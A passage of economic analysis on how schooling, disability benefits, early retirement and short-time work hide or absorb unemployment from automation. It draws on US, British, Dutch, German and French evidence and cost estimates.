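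The Depression probably kept more teenagers in school than the laws did. In the industrial Northeast, factory jobs had long drawn them away from school, and enrollment there rose once those jobs disappeared.

### The GI Bill

About 16 million Americans served in the Second World War. Many officials feared that their return, just as war production ended, would bring back the unemployment of the 1930s. In June 1944 Congress passed the Servicemen's Readjustment Act, known as the GI Bill. Gratitude and lobbying by veterans' groups also contributed to its passage. The act offered veterans who could not find work $20 a week for up to a year, and it paid up to $500 a year toward a veteran's tuition, plus a monthly living allowance.

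About 7.8 million veterans used the education and training benefits, 2.2 million of them at college. At the peak in 1947, about 1.15 million veterans were in college, roughly half of all students. The civilian labor force that year was about 59 million, and 3.9% of it was unemployed. If all the veterans in college had been unemployed instead, the rate would have been about 5.7%. Most of them would have found jobs in the booming economy, so college probably lowered unemployment by much less than this difference. The feared slump did not come, mainly because households and firms spent heavily after the war.

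The economist Marcus Stanley estimated that the GI Bill and its successor for Korean War veterans together raised college attainment by about 15% to 20% among men born between 1921 and 1933. Most of the gain went to men from better-off families.

Best describes the GI Bill as the first big push toward public student aid in the United States. The next came after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, when the federal government wanted more scientists and more equal access to college. The baby boomers were by then approaching working age, and the government also aimed to delay their entry into the labor market. Best has little doubt that this relieved unemployment in the 1960s and 1970s, but doesn't estimate by how much.

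### Britain's school-leaving age and youth training

Britain's attempts to raise the school-leaving age failed when the labor-market motive was strongest. The Labour government of 1929 to 1931 wanted to raise the age from 14 to 15, partly to reduce unemployment, but the House of Lords rejected the bill. A 1936 law set the change for September 1, 1939, but exempted children who had a suitable job to go to, which would have weakened any effect on the labor supply. War broke out two days after that date, and the government postponed the change.

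Britain was short of workers when it raised the school leaving age to 15 in 1947. Some ministers wanted to delay the reform again because it would take several hundred thousand young people out of the workforce, but the cabinet went ahead for educational reasons. The rise to 16 in 1972 also followed an educational argument, which an official report had made in 1959.

The 1947 reform is a good test of what compulsory schooling does for skills, because around half of children had been leaving at 14 and the reform made almost all of them stay another year. Early studies found that the extra year raised later pay by about 15%. Paul Devereux and Robert Hart used better earnings records and found a gain of 4% to 7% for men and none for women. Students may learn less from an extra year of school when it is compulsory than when they choose it.

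Britain most clearly used education and training to hold down youth unemployment in the 1980s. The Youth Training Scheme, which began in 1983, gave 16-year-old school leavers a year of work experience and some teaching, and paid them an allowance of £25 a week. The government extended it to two years in 1986. Ministers presented it as a way to build skills, but it grew out of an earlier emergency program for jobless teenagers, and people on it did not count as unemployed.

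In 1988 the British government withdrew benefits from most 16- and 17-year-olds and guaranteed them a training place instead. The main unemployment count included only people claiming benefits, so the change masked most unemployment among those who turned down a place. Economists mostly found that the training raised trainees' pay little or not at all.

### What a student gives up

Governments do not always need to push people into education, because a loss of jobs can do it for them. Charles, Hurst and Notowidigdo (2018), in *Housing Booms and Busts, Labor Market Opportunities, and College Attendance*, set out a simple model of the decision:

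**payoff from college = extra future earnings − tuition and interest − effort of studying − earnings given up now**

The last item is often the largest cost. Suppose an 18-year-old can either earn $30,000 a year or spend two years at a community college that charges $4,000 a year. She will work until 62 either way. The table shows how much the course must add to her yearly pay for her to break even, if she discounts future money at 3% a year and we ignore the effort of studying.

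| Yearly earnings she gives up | Total cost of two years | Yearly raise needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | $68,000 | about $2,900 |
| $15,000 | $38,000 | about $1,600 |
| Nothing | $8,000 | about $340 |

If a machine takes over the job a prospective student would have had, a course that adds $2,000 a year to her earnings can become worthwhile even though the course itself has not improved. So a rise in enrollment after an automation shock does not prove that people expect education to raise earnings more than it did before. Many may have less to lose by studying.

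Higher wages in low-paid jobs can draw people away from school. *Minimum Wage Gains, Community College Enrollment Losses*, from the Community College Research Center, describes a finding that community college enrollment falls when states raise their minimum wage.

### Housing booms and robots

The American housing boom of the early 2000s created many jobs that needed no degree, mostly in construction for young men and in real estate, finance and insurance for young women. Charles and colleagues used the boom to measure how better jobs affect enrollment. They identified when house prices in each metropolitan area suddenly began rising faster. Because incomes and populations change gradually, they attributed these sharp breaks to speculation rather than to anything about local students.

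Where the housing boom was larger, fewer young people went to college. In the third of areas where prices rose most, people born in 1983 were 2 percentage points less likely to have attended college than those elsewhere. There was no such gap among people born before the late 1970s. The decline was entirely at two-year colleges, and the share of people earning bachelor's degrees did not change. Charles and colleagues attribute about a quarter of the national slowdown in college attainment to the boom.

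When the boom ended, new school leavers enrolled at the old rates again. But those who had skipped college did not make up the missed schooling later, even after the jobs had gone. The evidence for this is less precise, but it fits the model, because people who wait have fewer working years left to benefit and more family commitments.

Di Giacomo and Lerch (2023), in *Automation and Human Capital Adjustment*, compared American commuting zones that adopted more and fewer industrial robots for reasons unrelated to local conditions. For every additional robot, four more people enrolled in college, mostly at local community colleges. A larger share of graduates had studied applied fields such as engineering, computer science and business. Di Giacomo and Lerch conclude that people enrolled mainly because worse job prospects meant they gave up less by studying, and secondarily because graduates'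 pay advantage had grown.

The United States added about 120,000 robots between 1993 and 2007, which at four extra students per robot would mean some 480,000 extra students. That is nearly as many as the half a million jobs that Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimate robots eliminated in the same period. This does not mean that each displaced worker went back to school. The extra students were usually between 18 and 35, and many had probably never worked in a factory. In an earlier account, Di Giacomo and Lerch estimated five extra students per robot but only one for every three displaced workers, which is hard to reconcile with half a million lost jobs. The exact ratio is therefore uncertain, but it is clear that robots increased enrollment.

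Germany has far more robots per worker than the United States. Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, used social security records for 402 German counties from 1994 to 2014. There were no robot counts by county, so they estimated each county's exposure by combining each industry's national growth in robots with the county's 1994 mix of industries. A county with many car plants therefore had high estimated exposure. To exclude causes specific to Germany, they predicted German robot adoption from robot installations in the same industries in other rich countries.

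One more robot per 1,000 workers lowered manufacturing employment by about 0.47% over the two decades, and new service jobs made up for the loss. Just over half of the fall came from manufacturers not hiring young people who had not yet started work in 1994. Workers already in the plants became more likely to stay, often in new tasks. The size of the loss is uncertain and could be zero under the more cautious of two statistical methods.

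Young people in the more exposed counties moved away from vocational training and toward colleges and universities. Dauth and colleagues treat this mainly as a gain in skills, and think young workers may even be better off in the long run. But the shift also reduces the labor supply, because a German apprentice works for a firm and counts as employed, while a university student without a job is outside the labor force for several years.

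### The cost, and who misses out

Most of the evidence concerns people at the start of their careers. Someone who loses a job at 50 has far fewer years to recover the same costs. If she could earn $30,000 a year and spent two years on the same course, she would need a raise of about $8,100 a year to break even by 62, nearly three times what the 18-year-old needs. Few displaced workers enroll. Estimates for Ohio suggest that for every 100 people who lose their jobs, about one enrolls in a public college as a result, compared with 2.5 among manufacturing workers.

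Students who borrow also keep paying for their schooling after they start work. A loan of $30,000 at 6.5% interest takes about $4,100 a year to repay over ten years. A graduate whose degree adds less than that to her annual pay has less to spend during those years than if she had never enrolled, even before counting the wages she gave up. Because students often pay to be out of the labor force, while early retirees on a pension receive an income, schooling shares the cost of an automation shock less evenly than it appears to.

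Nobody knows in advance which skills employers will want. In 1981, Best thought the United States already had too many highly educated workers. College graduates' pay advantage over people with only a high-school diploma had dropped from 53% to 40% around 1970, and Best expected young people to lose interest in long schooling. Instead, the advantage grew sharply during the 1980s, and enrollment kept rising.

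Computer science is a recent example of the opposite mistake. The number of computer science undergraduates at the University of Tennessee in Knoxville rose from 291 in 2015 to 672 in 2024, then fell 17% in a year, according to MarketWatch (2026). Someone who chose the major in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, was due to graduate in 2026. By then AI agents were doing much of the work that firms used to give to new programmers, and ABC News' *AI boom means everyone wants to dabble in computer science* (2026) reports that entry-level hiring had cooled.

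Best concluded that education is an expensive way to shrink the labor force and that governments should judge it by its other benefits. The cost is a weaker objection when a country needs the skills anyway or when the alternative is several years of unemployment.

### What students are choosing now

Americans' responses to AI are easier to see in their choice of subject than in their decisions about whether to enroll. The table shows changes in enrollment between fall 2025 and fall 2026, from the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026).

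| | Computer and information science | Health |
|---|---|---|
| Four-year colleges | −12.4% | +6.2% |
| Two-year colleges | −12.3% | +4.3% |
| Graduate programs | −10.4% | +2.0% |

Total undergraduate enrollment rose by 0.6%, after growing 2.4% the year before. Palmer and Knott (2026), in *Preliminary Enrollment Data Shows Slower Growth*, note that only about 46% of institutions had reported, so the totals may change in January. The drop in computer science enrollment is too large and too uniform for the remaining reports to reverse. Enrollment in the field at four-year colleges was already down by more than 8% in the spring.

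The Clearinghouse counts enrollments by field and does not track individual students, so its figures cannot show whether a teenager who would have studied programming chose nursing, physics or a job. The growth in health programs suggests that some students are looking for work that AI seems less likely to take over. *Passion vs. paycheck* (Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett, 2026) reports that loan costs and a weaker job market are pushing students in the same direction, so AI is not the only reason.

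Others are learning about AI without making it their career. A psychology student at Virginia Commonwealth University told the Associated Press that a minor in AI was "giving me an edge". Northwestern University's computer science department has fewer new majors but is trying to hire three more professors because so many students from other subjects want its classes. Students who take an AI minor don't count as computer science majors, so interest in the subject has fallen less than the number of majors.

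Schooling absorbed some of the robot shock because robots took jobs that did not require a degree, which reduced the wages people gave up by going to college. AI may also reduce the pay graduates can expect, since it can do many of the office tasks they start out on. If so, young people could respond to AI by studying less or by choosing shorter, more practical courses.

The fall 2026 figures fit that possibility only loosely. Community colleges were the only type of institution where enrollment clearly grew, by 1.2%. Enrollment fell by 0.7% among 18-year-olds and 0.8% among people aged 21 to 24.

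Enrollment in master's programs fell by 3.7%, although recent graduates might be expected to wait out a bad job market in graduate school. New limits on federal loans to graduate students took effect this academic year and may explain part of the fall. But *New, Full-Time Enrollees in Science, Health Grad Programs Dropped 10% Last Year* (Quinn, 2026) reports that the number of new full-time graduate students in science, engineering and health had already fallen by 10% between 2024 and 2025, before the limits applied. The number of international students also declined in 2025, for reasons that had little to do with AI. Young Americans are changing their majors, but there is no sign so far that AI is keeping them in education longer.

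## Disability benefits as hidden unemployment

Someone who loses a job at 50 is usually too old to start a degree and too young to draw a pension. If she also has a bad back or depression, a disability benefit may be the only lasting income she can get, even if she worked with the same condition for years.

### How job loss leads to a claim

US disability insurance provides a monthly benefit and health coverage to insured workers whose medical condition keeps them from any "substantial gainful activity." People who are still working can rarely claim it. In 1999, earning more than $500 a month automatically disqualified an applicant. A machine operator with a damaged knee therefore has to give up her wage before she can apply, and officials may then turn her down. Most people in her position keep working. If the plant closes, she loses her wage anyway, so she risks little by applying.

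In *The Rise in the Disability Rolls and the Decline in Unemployment* (2003), the economists Autor and Duggan use the term "conditional applicants" for people who would apply for disability benefits if they lost their job but not otherwise. How many of them receive benefits depends on how strictly officials screen claims and how the benefit compares with the wage they could earn.

Only about 28% of new American disability beneficiaries returned to work over several years, according to official figures cited in *Automation and Disability* (Vu and Yin, 2026). Applying can itself end a career, because cases that go to a judge on appeal take more than two years on average and applicants can do very little paid work in the meantime. A one-year slump can therefore remove someone from the labor force permanently.

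### The American rolls after 1984

In the late 1970s, the Social Security Administration tightened its screening because the disability rolls were growing. The share of applicants awarded benefits fell from 45% in 1976 to 32% in 1980. Congress then ordered more frequent reviews of people already on the rolls, and within three years officials had ended the benefits of more than 380,000 people, 40% of those they reviewed. This happened during a deep recession, and 17 states refused to comply.

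In 1984 Congress reversed course and required officials to give more weight to pain and to the opinion of the applicant's own doctor. Officials also had to judge mental illness by how well a person could function at work, and to consider several minor conditions together. They could no longer stop a benefit without evidence that the person's health had improved.

Benefits were also rising relative to low wages, which nobody had planned. The formula replaces 90% of the first slice of a worker's average monthly earnings, 32% of the second slice and 15% of the rest. If the first two slices end at $500 and $3,000, close to their 1999 values, someone with average earnings of $1,500 gets $770, or 51%, and someone with $4,000 gets $1,400, or 35%.

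To calculate the average, officials scale up past earnings in line with the growth in average wages across the economy. If a worker's past earnings scale up to $1,500 a month but she now earns only $1,200, the same $770 replaces 64% of her wage. The slices grow with average wages too, so more of her earnings fall into the 90% slice. Low-paid workers' wages fell far behind the average in the 1980s and 1990s, but their benefits did not. The table shows the potential benefit for men aged 55 to 61 as a percentage of their current earnings.

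| Position in the earnings distribution | Cash, 1979 | Cash, 1999 | With health coverage, 1979 | With health coverage, 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 52% | 74% | 67% | 104% |
| 50th percentile | 37% | 47% | 36% | 47% |
| 90th percentile | 20% | 24% | 19% | 23% |

By 1999, a low-paid man nearing 60 would have been slightly better off on the rolls than at work, once health coverage is included.

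Between 1984 and 2001, the share of people aged 25 to 64 on disability insurance rose by 60%, to 3.7%, although the population's health was improving. Looser screening and higher relative benefits contributed to the rise, and Autor and Duggan (2006) add that many more women had by then worked long enough to be insured.

The 1984 law applied everywhere at once while low-skilled jobs were disappearing, so the effect of the rules is hard to separate from that of a worsening job market. Autor and Duggan made two comparisons between states. The first uses the fact that the benefit formula is the same nationwide. Benefits therefore replace more of a typical wage in low-wage states, and a change in national screening should have more effect there. High school dropouts in low-wage states were more likely than dropouts elsewhere to join or stay in the labor force when officials tightened the rules,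 and more likely to leave it after 1984. Better-educated workers showed no such pattern.

For the second comparison, they predicted each state's job losses from its mix of industries and from how those industries fared in other states. This excludes job losses with purely local causes. For a predicted loss of the same size, applications for disability insurance were two to three times as high after the reform as before. When dropouts lost work between 1978 and 1984, about half of the fall in their employment appeared as unemployment and half as people leaving the labor force. After 1984, nearly all of the fall appeared as people leaving.

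They then estimated the effect on the national unemployment rate:

1. The industries that employed dropouts shrank by about 8.5% relative to others between 1984 and 1998.
2. After 1984, each 1% loss pushed an extra 0.34% of dropouts out of the labor force instead of into unemployment. This adds up to 2.9% of all dropouts.
3. Dropouts made up 12.1% of adults aged 25 to 64, and 80.3% of all adults that age were in the labor force. The unemployment rate was therefore lower by 2.9 × 0.121 ÷ 0.803, or 0.44 percentage points.

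The unemployment rate for that age group was 3.4% in 1998, so it would have been about 13% higher without the 1984 changes. Autor and Duggan (2001) had estimated the effect at two-thirds of a percentage point in an earlier draft, *The Rise in Disability Recipiency and the Decline in Unemployment*.

The direction of this result is more certain than its size. The 0.34 in the second step has a standard error of 0.16, so the usual margin of error allows an effect anywhere from almost zero to about 0.85 points. The calculation also assumes that everyone who left would otherwise have been looking for work.

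### Coal country

Coal provides a cleaner test because its price depends on world energy markets, not on the health of people in mining counties. The price soared in the 1970s and collapsed in the 1980s. *The Impact of Economic Conditions on Participation in Disability Programs* (Black, Daniel and Sanders, 2002) found that disability payments moved in the opposite direction to local earnings. When earnings fell by 10%, disability insurance payments rose by 3% to 4%, and payments under Supplemental Security Income, a separate program for disabled people with little money, rose by 4% to 7%.

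These figures may understate how many people claim benefits because work has disappeared. Mining injures people, so injuries alone should raise the number of valid claims in a boom and lower it in a bust. Claims also responded much more to lasting changes in earnings than to temporary ones. This makes sense if applying is slow and costly, and it suggests that a permanent loss of jobs to machines would lead to more claims than a recession of the same depth.

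### The Dutch disease

The Netherlands was the most extreme case. Its 1967 disability insurance law covered every worker against any illness or injury, whether or not work had caused it, and workers could qualify after losing as little as 15% of their earning capacity. The share of insured workers on the benefit rose from 4% in the late 1960s to about 12% in the mid-1980s (Koning and Lindeboom 2015, *The Rise and Fall of Disability Insurance Enrollment in the Netherlands*).

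In the 1970s and 1980s, Dutch employers and unions both had reasons to prefer disability insurance to unemployment insurance. Disability benefits lasted until the old-age pension began at 65 and did not require recipients to look for work. Collective agreements often raised the benefits from 70% of pay to 80% or even 90% in the first years. An employer who dismissed an older worker could owe three or four years' salary in severance, but paid nothing extra if the worker moved to disability insurance. *Disability Insurance and Labor Market Exit Routes in the Netherlands* describes disability insurance as employers' "path of least resistance" for shedding staff from the mid-1970s, and notes that workers found it more socially acceptable than unemployment.

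The people who ran the system had the same interests. Until the 1990s, boards of union and employer representatives administered the insurance in each industry. Until 1987, officials could also grant a full benefit to a partly disabled person who was unlikely to find suitable work, so a shortage of jobs could count toward disability.

The scheme eased the country's shift from industry to services by letting firms in declining sectors lay off large numbers of people without much conflict. For many older workers it amounted to early retirement. Someone who received 80% of their old pay until 65 had a secure income without working, so the scheme partly absorbed these workers as well as hiding their unemployment. But it probably opened few jobs for others, because firms used it mainly to shed workers they no longer needed.

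Estimates of how much unemployment the scheme hid vary. Using medical records from the 1980s, Leo Aarts and Philip de Jong concluded that between 33% and 51% of recipients were hidden unemployed. Koning and Daniel van Vuuren used the way entry varied with wages and growth in each sector to estimate that about a quarter of new entrants between 1993 and 2002 were hidden unemployed. The two estimates cover different groups and periods, so both could be right.

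In 1990 Prime Minister Ruud Lubbers said that the Netherlands was sick. By 2002 about 990,000 people in a country of 16 million were drawing a disability benefit, including those in separate schemes for the self-employed and for people disabled since youth.

### How the Dutch closed the route

The government first tried to make benefits less attractive and later made employers responsible for keeping people at work.

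| Year | Change | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | Lower benefits, and new medical examinations for people already on them | Collective agreements made up most of the cut, and the examinations ended after two years |
| 1996 | Employers pay for their own workers' sick leave | Fewer absences |
| 1998 | Experience rating, with employers bearing the cost of the first five years of benefits | Little at first, though firms later cut new claims by about 15% after an unexpected rise in their contributions |
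| 2002 | Gatekeeper protocol | New awards fell from 1.4% of insured workers in 2001 to 0.8% in 2004 |
| 2004 | Waiting period before a claim doubles to two years | Reinforced the protocol |
| 2006 | Minimum loss of earning capacity rises from 15% to 35% | Many more refusals and fewer partial benefits |

Koning and Lindeboom consider the Gatekeeper protocol the most effective of these measures. It requires the employer and the sick worker to assess the problem within six weeks and agree on a return-to-work plan within eight. Officials accept a disability claim only if it includes a report on what both have done, and an employer who skipped steps may have to keep paying wages. Someone with back pain therefore gets help in the second month, while returning to work is still realistic.

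The rolls shrank slowly because only about 11% of recipients left each year, including those who died or reached pension age. In the long run, the share of workers on a benefit equals the share of workers awarded one each year divided by the share of recipients who leave each year. With awards at 1.4% a year, that comes to about 13%. At the 2012 rate of 0.5%, it would be about 4.5%. The actual share in 2012 was still 7.2%, down from 11% in 2001.

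The 1993 examinations provide the best evidence on what happens to people who lose a benefit. The stricter rules applied to recipients who were under 45 on August 1 of that year. Borghans, Gielen and Luttmer (2014), in *Social Support Substitution and the Earnings Rebound*, compared people born just before and just after the cutoff, who were otherwise almost identical. Two years later, the younger group had replaced €30 of every €100 in lost disability benefits with other benefits and €62 with earnings. After eight years, other benefits replaced only €14, while earnings replaced about as much as before.

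The €30 is an amount of money, not the share of people who moved to another benefit. The share drawing some other benefit rose by 4.5 percentage points, from a base of 14%, while the share on disability benefits fell by about 5 points. These changes do not mean that nine in ten people who lost a disability benefit moved to another one, because someone with a reduced disability benefit could also draw unemployment benefit.

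Even people whom doctors had classified as fully disabled made up about half of their lost benefits by earning more. Many long-term recipients could do some work. But everyone near the cutoff was about 45, and a 60-year-old would probably have had more trouble finding a job.

The later reforms had less encouraging results for people in poor health. Among Dutch men who rated their health as less than good, the share on any benefit fell from 46.9% to 38.1% between 2002 and 2010, but the share in work rose only from 55.8% to 57.2%. Their employment still held up better than that of healthy men, which fell by about 3 points over the same period, but more men in poor health had neither a job nor a benefit.

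Employers may also have become more reluctant to hire people who might get sick. Until 2016 they did not bear the cost when temporary workers went on disability benefits. The share of new awards going to people without a permanent contract rose from 42% in 2007 to 55% in 2011.

### Britain's former mining areas

Britain's coal mines shed most of their workers in the 1980s and early 1990s, yet unemployment in mining districts did not rise as much as expected. According to an article in Times Higher Education, fewer people there were claiming unemployment benefit than ten years earlier. The geographers Christina Beatty and Steve Fothergill, of Sheffield Hallam University, estimated that men's real unemployment rate in pit villages could be 30%, while the official rate was 10% to 15%. The difference consisted of men on sickness benefits, in early retirement or on government training schemes.

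Beatty and Fothergill count people on incapacity benefits as hidden unemployed if they could reasonably be expected to have a job in a fully employed economy. They estimate the number by comparing each district with places where jobs are plentiful. For example, if 11% of adults in a hypothetical mining district claim incapacity benefits, compared with 4% in a prosperous one, and poorer health explains 3 of the 7 extra percentage points, the other 4 are hidden unemployment.

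On this approach, about 1 million of the 2.7 million people then on incapacity benefits were hidden unemployed, according to Innovations Report's *'Real level' of unemployment still far higher than official figures*. *The real level of unemployment 2017* (Beatty, Fothergill and Gore, 2017) put Britain's real unemployment that year at nearly 2.3 million, compared with 1.5 million on the standard survey measure.

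The estimates depend heavily on the adjustment for health. *The persistence of hidden unemployment among incapacity claimants* (Beatty and Fothergill, 2023) uses an updated adjustment. If long-term joblessness has made a district's residents sicker, the method attributes their claims to health even though missing jobs originally caused them. It also assumes that prosperous districts have no hidden unemployment. Both problems would make the estimates too low. The estimates would be too high if the adjustment fails to capture all the damage mining does to lungs and joints.

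Many people in Britain's former coalfields still claim benefits, decades after the pits closed. *The State of the Coalfields 2024* (Fothergill, Gore and Leather, 2024) reports that almost 600,000 people there, one in six working-age adults, claimed out-of-work benefits. Just over 400,000 of them were on incapacity benefits, according to an MP's speech in Parallel Parliament's *Coalfield Communities*. Someone who was 25 when the pits closed in 1985 would have been 64 in 2024, so many of today's claimants probably never worked in a mine.

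### Whether automation adds to the rolls

The coal and Dutch cases show that disability rolls grow when jobs disappear, but automation was only one cause of those job losses. Direct studies of how automation affects disability rolls have produced conflicting results.

In a 2024 paper that Vu and Yin summarize, Di Giacomo and Lerch found that American areas with more industrial robots had more people on disability insurance. Middle-aged workers moved onto disability benefits, older ones retired early and younger ones went back to school. In Norway, Bratsberg and colleagues followed people who had routine jobs in 2003. By 2019 they were less likely than others to be employed and more likely to be on a disability pension or dead.

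Vu and Yin estimate that robots lowered the employment rate of people who already had disabilities by 3.4 percentage points between 1993 and 2014, almost the same as the 3.7 points for other workers. The loss was about 5.5 points for people with impaired sight or hearing, perhaps because robots take over tasks such as visual inspection. They detected no loss for people with cognitive difficulties. The overall effects look too large, since the best-known American estimate implies a loss of about 0.3 points for the average area. The comparison between groups is therefore more useful than the totals.

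In *Automation and the Decline in Social Security Disability Insurance Applications*, El Cheikh Taha, Nunley and colleagues found that more automated areas had fewer applications for disability insurance, the opposite of Di Giacomo and Lerch's finding. They used confidential counts of applications from local labor markets between 2005 and 2019, and measured automation by the share of workers in routine occupations and by exposure to industrial robots. The effect was largest among people aged 35 to 54, smaller among those aged 55 to 64, and absent among those under 35.

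One possible explanation is that robots make work safer. Gihleb and colleagues found that a large increase in robot use (one standard deviation) prevented about 1.2 injuries a year per 100 full-time workers. Robots displace workers once but reduce injury claims every year. Suppose robots in a town eliminate 500 jobs and prevent 500 injuries a year. If 10% of the displaced workers apply for disability benefits and 2% of the injured would have done so, automation adds 50 claims at the start and prevents 10 a year. Cumulative claims are then higher than they would have been without robots for the first five years, and lower after that.

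The studies also differ in what they count and when:

- Di Giacomo and Lerch studied enrollment, and El Cheikh Taha and colleagues studied applications. Enrollment can keep rising while applications fall, as long as new awards outnumber the people who leave.
- Many of the people most likely to apply may already have been on the rolls by the 2010s. The recession that began in 2007 alone led to nearly a million extra applications.
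- El Cheikh Taha and colleagues divided each age group's applications by an area's whole population. If automated areas lost middle-aged residents faster than others, applications from that group would fall even if each person was as likely to apply as before.

The evidence on office work is thinner. The Center for Retirement Research's *Is Job Automation Connected to Disability?* describes a study by April Yanyuan Wu of the previous jobs of applicants for disability benefits. Between 2007 and 2014, the share of those jobs that required computer skills rose by 18 percentage points, faster than in the workforce as a whole. Wu found no direct evidence that a lack of those skills led people to apply.

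Eligibility rules probably matter as much as automation in determining how many workers move onto disability benefits. Earlier American studies covered years when workers who would apply only if they lost their jobs could qualify fairly easily. By 2003 the Dutch government had made qualifying much harder, which may help explain why benefits replaced so little of the income that workers at automating Dutch firms lost.

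### Where the caseloads stand

The US disability insurance rolls have been shrinking since 2014. Autor and Duggan had predicted that they would grow by another 40% relative to the population, to about 5% of adults under 65. Their prediction was roughly right by 2014, when almost 9 million disabled workers received benefits. The number then fell every year, to about 7.2 million at the end of 2024. Applications had begun to fall in 2010, as the job market recovered and the baby boomers started moving from disability insurance to retirement pensions.

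Britain's caseload has grown instead. About 2.8 million working-age people were outside the labor force because of long-term sickness in early 2025, compared with about 2.1 million before the pandemic. Nelson, in *Out-of-work benefits total hits 6.5m*, compares the number of people on any out-of-work benefit with the 1.67 million whom the government classed as unemployed. The gap between the two totals is far larger than hidden unemployment as Beatty and Fothergill define it, because it includes people too ill for any job and others, such as carers, whom the rules do not expect to work. Since April 2026, most new claimants with a serious health condition have received about half the extra payment that earlier claimants get, which lowers the benefit relative to a wage.

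### Illness and joblessness at once

Fothergill says that a million hidden unemployed people on incapacity benefits does not mean a million fraudulent claims, though "hidden unemployed" can sound like an accusation that claimants are pretending to be ill. A former miner with damaged lungs may be truly ill and still able to do a desk job, so he might have been in work if he had lived where jobs were plentiful.

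Job loss can also make people ill. El Cheikh Taha and colleagues cite research that links robots to more overdose deaths and worse mental health in parts of the United States, even as injuries fell. A rise in disability claims after a factory closes therefore does not prove that healthy people are using benefits in place of a wage, since some claimants may have become too sick to work because of the closure.

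The best American evidence on individual claimants comes from the partly random assignment of cases to examiners. Some examiners are stricter than others, so similar applicants can get different decisions. Nicole Maestas and colleagues found that, among applicants whose outcome depended on the examiner, the employment rate two years later would have been 28 percentage points higher without the benefit. The benefit probably kept more than a quarter of these applicants out of work. It did not affect whether most of the others worked, and many would have had neither a wage nor a benefit if refused.

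## What the levers cost and how hard they are to reverse

A disability benefit costs the state more than the monthly payment. If the recipient would otherwise have worked, the state also loses the taxes and social contributions on her wages. An early pension has the same double cost. Some of the money comes back when an employer fills the vacated job with someone who was drawing unemployment benefit:

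**net yearly cost of an exit = benefit paid + tax lost − refill rate × (unemployment benefit saved + tax gained)**

Suppose a 60-year-old leaves work on a pension of €27,500 a year. Her job brought in €17,500 in taxes and contributions, and an unemployed person draws €20,000 in benefits. The table assumes that her replacement earns the same wage.

| Refill rate | Net yearly cost per exit | Net yearly cost per jobless person hired |
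|---|---|---|
| 0% | €45,000 | – |
| 20% | €37,500 | €187,500 |
| 57% | about €23,600 | about €41,400 |
| 100% | €7,500 | €7,500 |

Drèze found that employers refilled 10% to 20% of vacated jobs in some schemes that did not require them to hire a replacement, and local figures from Italy's 2011 reform imply a rate of about 57%. Even when employers refill every job, the state pays a net €7,500 a year per retiree, because the pension is larger than the unemployment benefit it saves.

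An early pension costs the state less if the worker was about to lose her job anyway. The state would then have lost her taxes and paid her unemployment benefit, so the pension adds only the €7,500 a year difference for as long as she would have stayed unemployed. If she would have been jobless until 65, five years of pension cost an extra €37,500. If she would have found an equally paid job after one year, they cost an extra €187,500. Finnish evidence that people worked longer once they lost access to the unemployment tunnel suggests that some early retirees are closer to the second case.

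Short-time work keeps workers in their jobs, so its cost depends on how many jobs it saves. If the same worker goes down to half her hours and the state pays her half an unemployment benefit, the state spends €10,000 and loses €8,750 in tax. That is half the €37,500 it would have lost if she had become unemployed. The scheme therefore breaks even if half of the jobs it supports would otherwise have disappeared.

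### What governments have spent

Dares' *Les comptes de l'emploi*, from the French labor ministry's statistics office, sorts spending on employment policies into seven headings, including unemployment benefit, early retirement and short-time work. Dares' *Comptes de l'emploi et de la formation professionnelle 1989* (1990) puts the total at 0.9% of GDP in 1973 and 3.6% in 1985. Registered job seekers rose from 394,000 to about 2.5 million over the same period, so much of the increase paid for unemployment itself.

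In 2025 France decided to freeze a planned rise in its pension age. RTL's *70.000 néo-retraités supplémentaires* (2026) reports that the head of the national pension fund expects nearly 70,000 extra retirees in 2026, at a cost of €3.3 billion. That is about €47,000 each, which seems too high for people who retire partway through the year, so the sum may cover a longer period. Malakoff Humanis' *Suspension de la réforme des retraites*, an insurer's leaflet from autumn 2025, put the cost at €100 million for 2026 and €1.4 billion for 2027.

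The cost of the payroll-tax relief that came with the 35-hour week is hard to isolate. The ministry's accounts for 1999 listed working-time measures separately, but in 2003 the government merged the relief with a general subsidy for low wages, and firms no longer had to shorten their hours to get it. Dares (2009) puts spending on all general employment measures in 2007 at €33 billion. The 35-hour relief cost less than that, because the total also includes an in-work tax credit and exemptions for certain areas and industries.

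The German figure is firmer. Brinkmann and colleagues cite the federal audit office's estimate that Kurzarbeit cost €22.1 billion in 2020, or about €7,400 for each of the roughly 3 million people on short time in an average month.

At the end of 2024, about 7.2 million disabled workers received American disability insurance, and the average benefit was around $1,580 a month. That comes to some $137 billion a year, not counting payments to family members and the cost of health coverage.

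| Lever | Spending | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Early retirement and other employment programs, France, 1985 (Dares) | 170 billion francs, 3.6% of GDP | Mainly contributors to social insurance and taxpayers |
| Pension-age freeze, France, 2026 (RTL) | €3.3 billion | Mainly workers and employers, through pension contributions |
| Short-time work, Germany, 2020 (Brinkmann and colleagues) | €22.1 billion | Workers and employers through unemployment insurance, and short-time workers through lost pay |
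| Relief for the 35-hour week, France, 2007 (Dares) | Less than €33 billion | Taxpayers |
| Disability insurance, United States, 2024 (recipients × average benefit) | About $137 billion | Workers and employers, through a tax of 1.8% of wages |
| GI Bill education and training, 1944–56 (Veterans Administration) | $14.5 billion | Taxpayers, and veterans through the wages they gave up |

The GI Bill cost about $1,900 per student in the money of the time. American public schools now spend about $16,500 a year on each pupil, so one extra year for the 4 million people who turn 18 annually would cost about $66 billion. If half of them would otherwise have been in the labor force, the government would spend $33,000 for each person it kept out of the labor force and would also lose the taxes they would have paid.

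Public spending figures don't include what workers lose. Students give up wages while they study, and a German worker on ordinary Kurzarbeit loses 40% of the pay for the missing hours. The French 35-hour week left monthly pay unchanged, but some lower-skilled workers lost their jobs. Early retirees usually lose the least, because contributions from those still working fund their pensions.

### France's pension age, from 60 to 64

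In 1982 most French workers had to reach 65 to get a full pension. A government ordinance of March 26 that year lowered the age to 60 from April 1, 1983, for workers with 37.5 years of contributions, according to Vie publique's official chronology, *Les réformes des régimes de retraite de 1982 à 2023* (2023). The supplementary schemes now had to pay full pensions to people between 60 and 65, and an agreement in February 1983 set up a separate body to fund these pensions.

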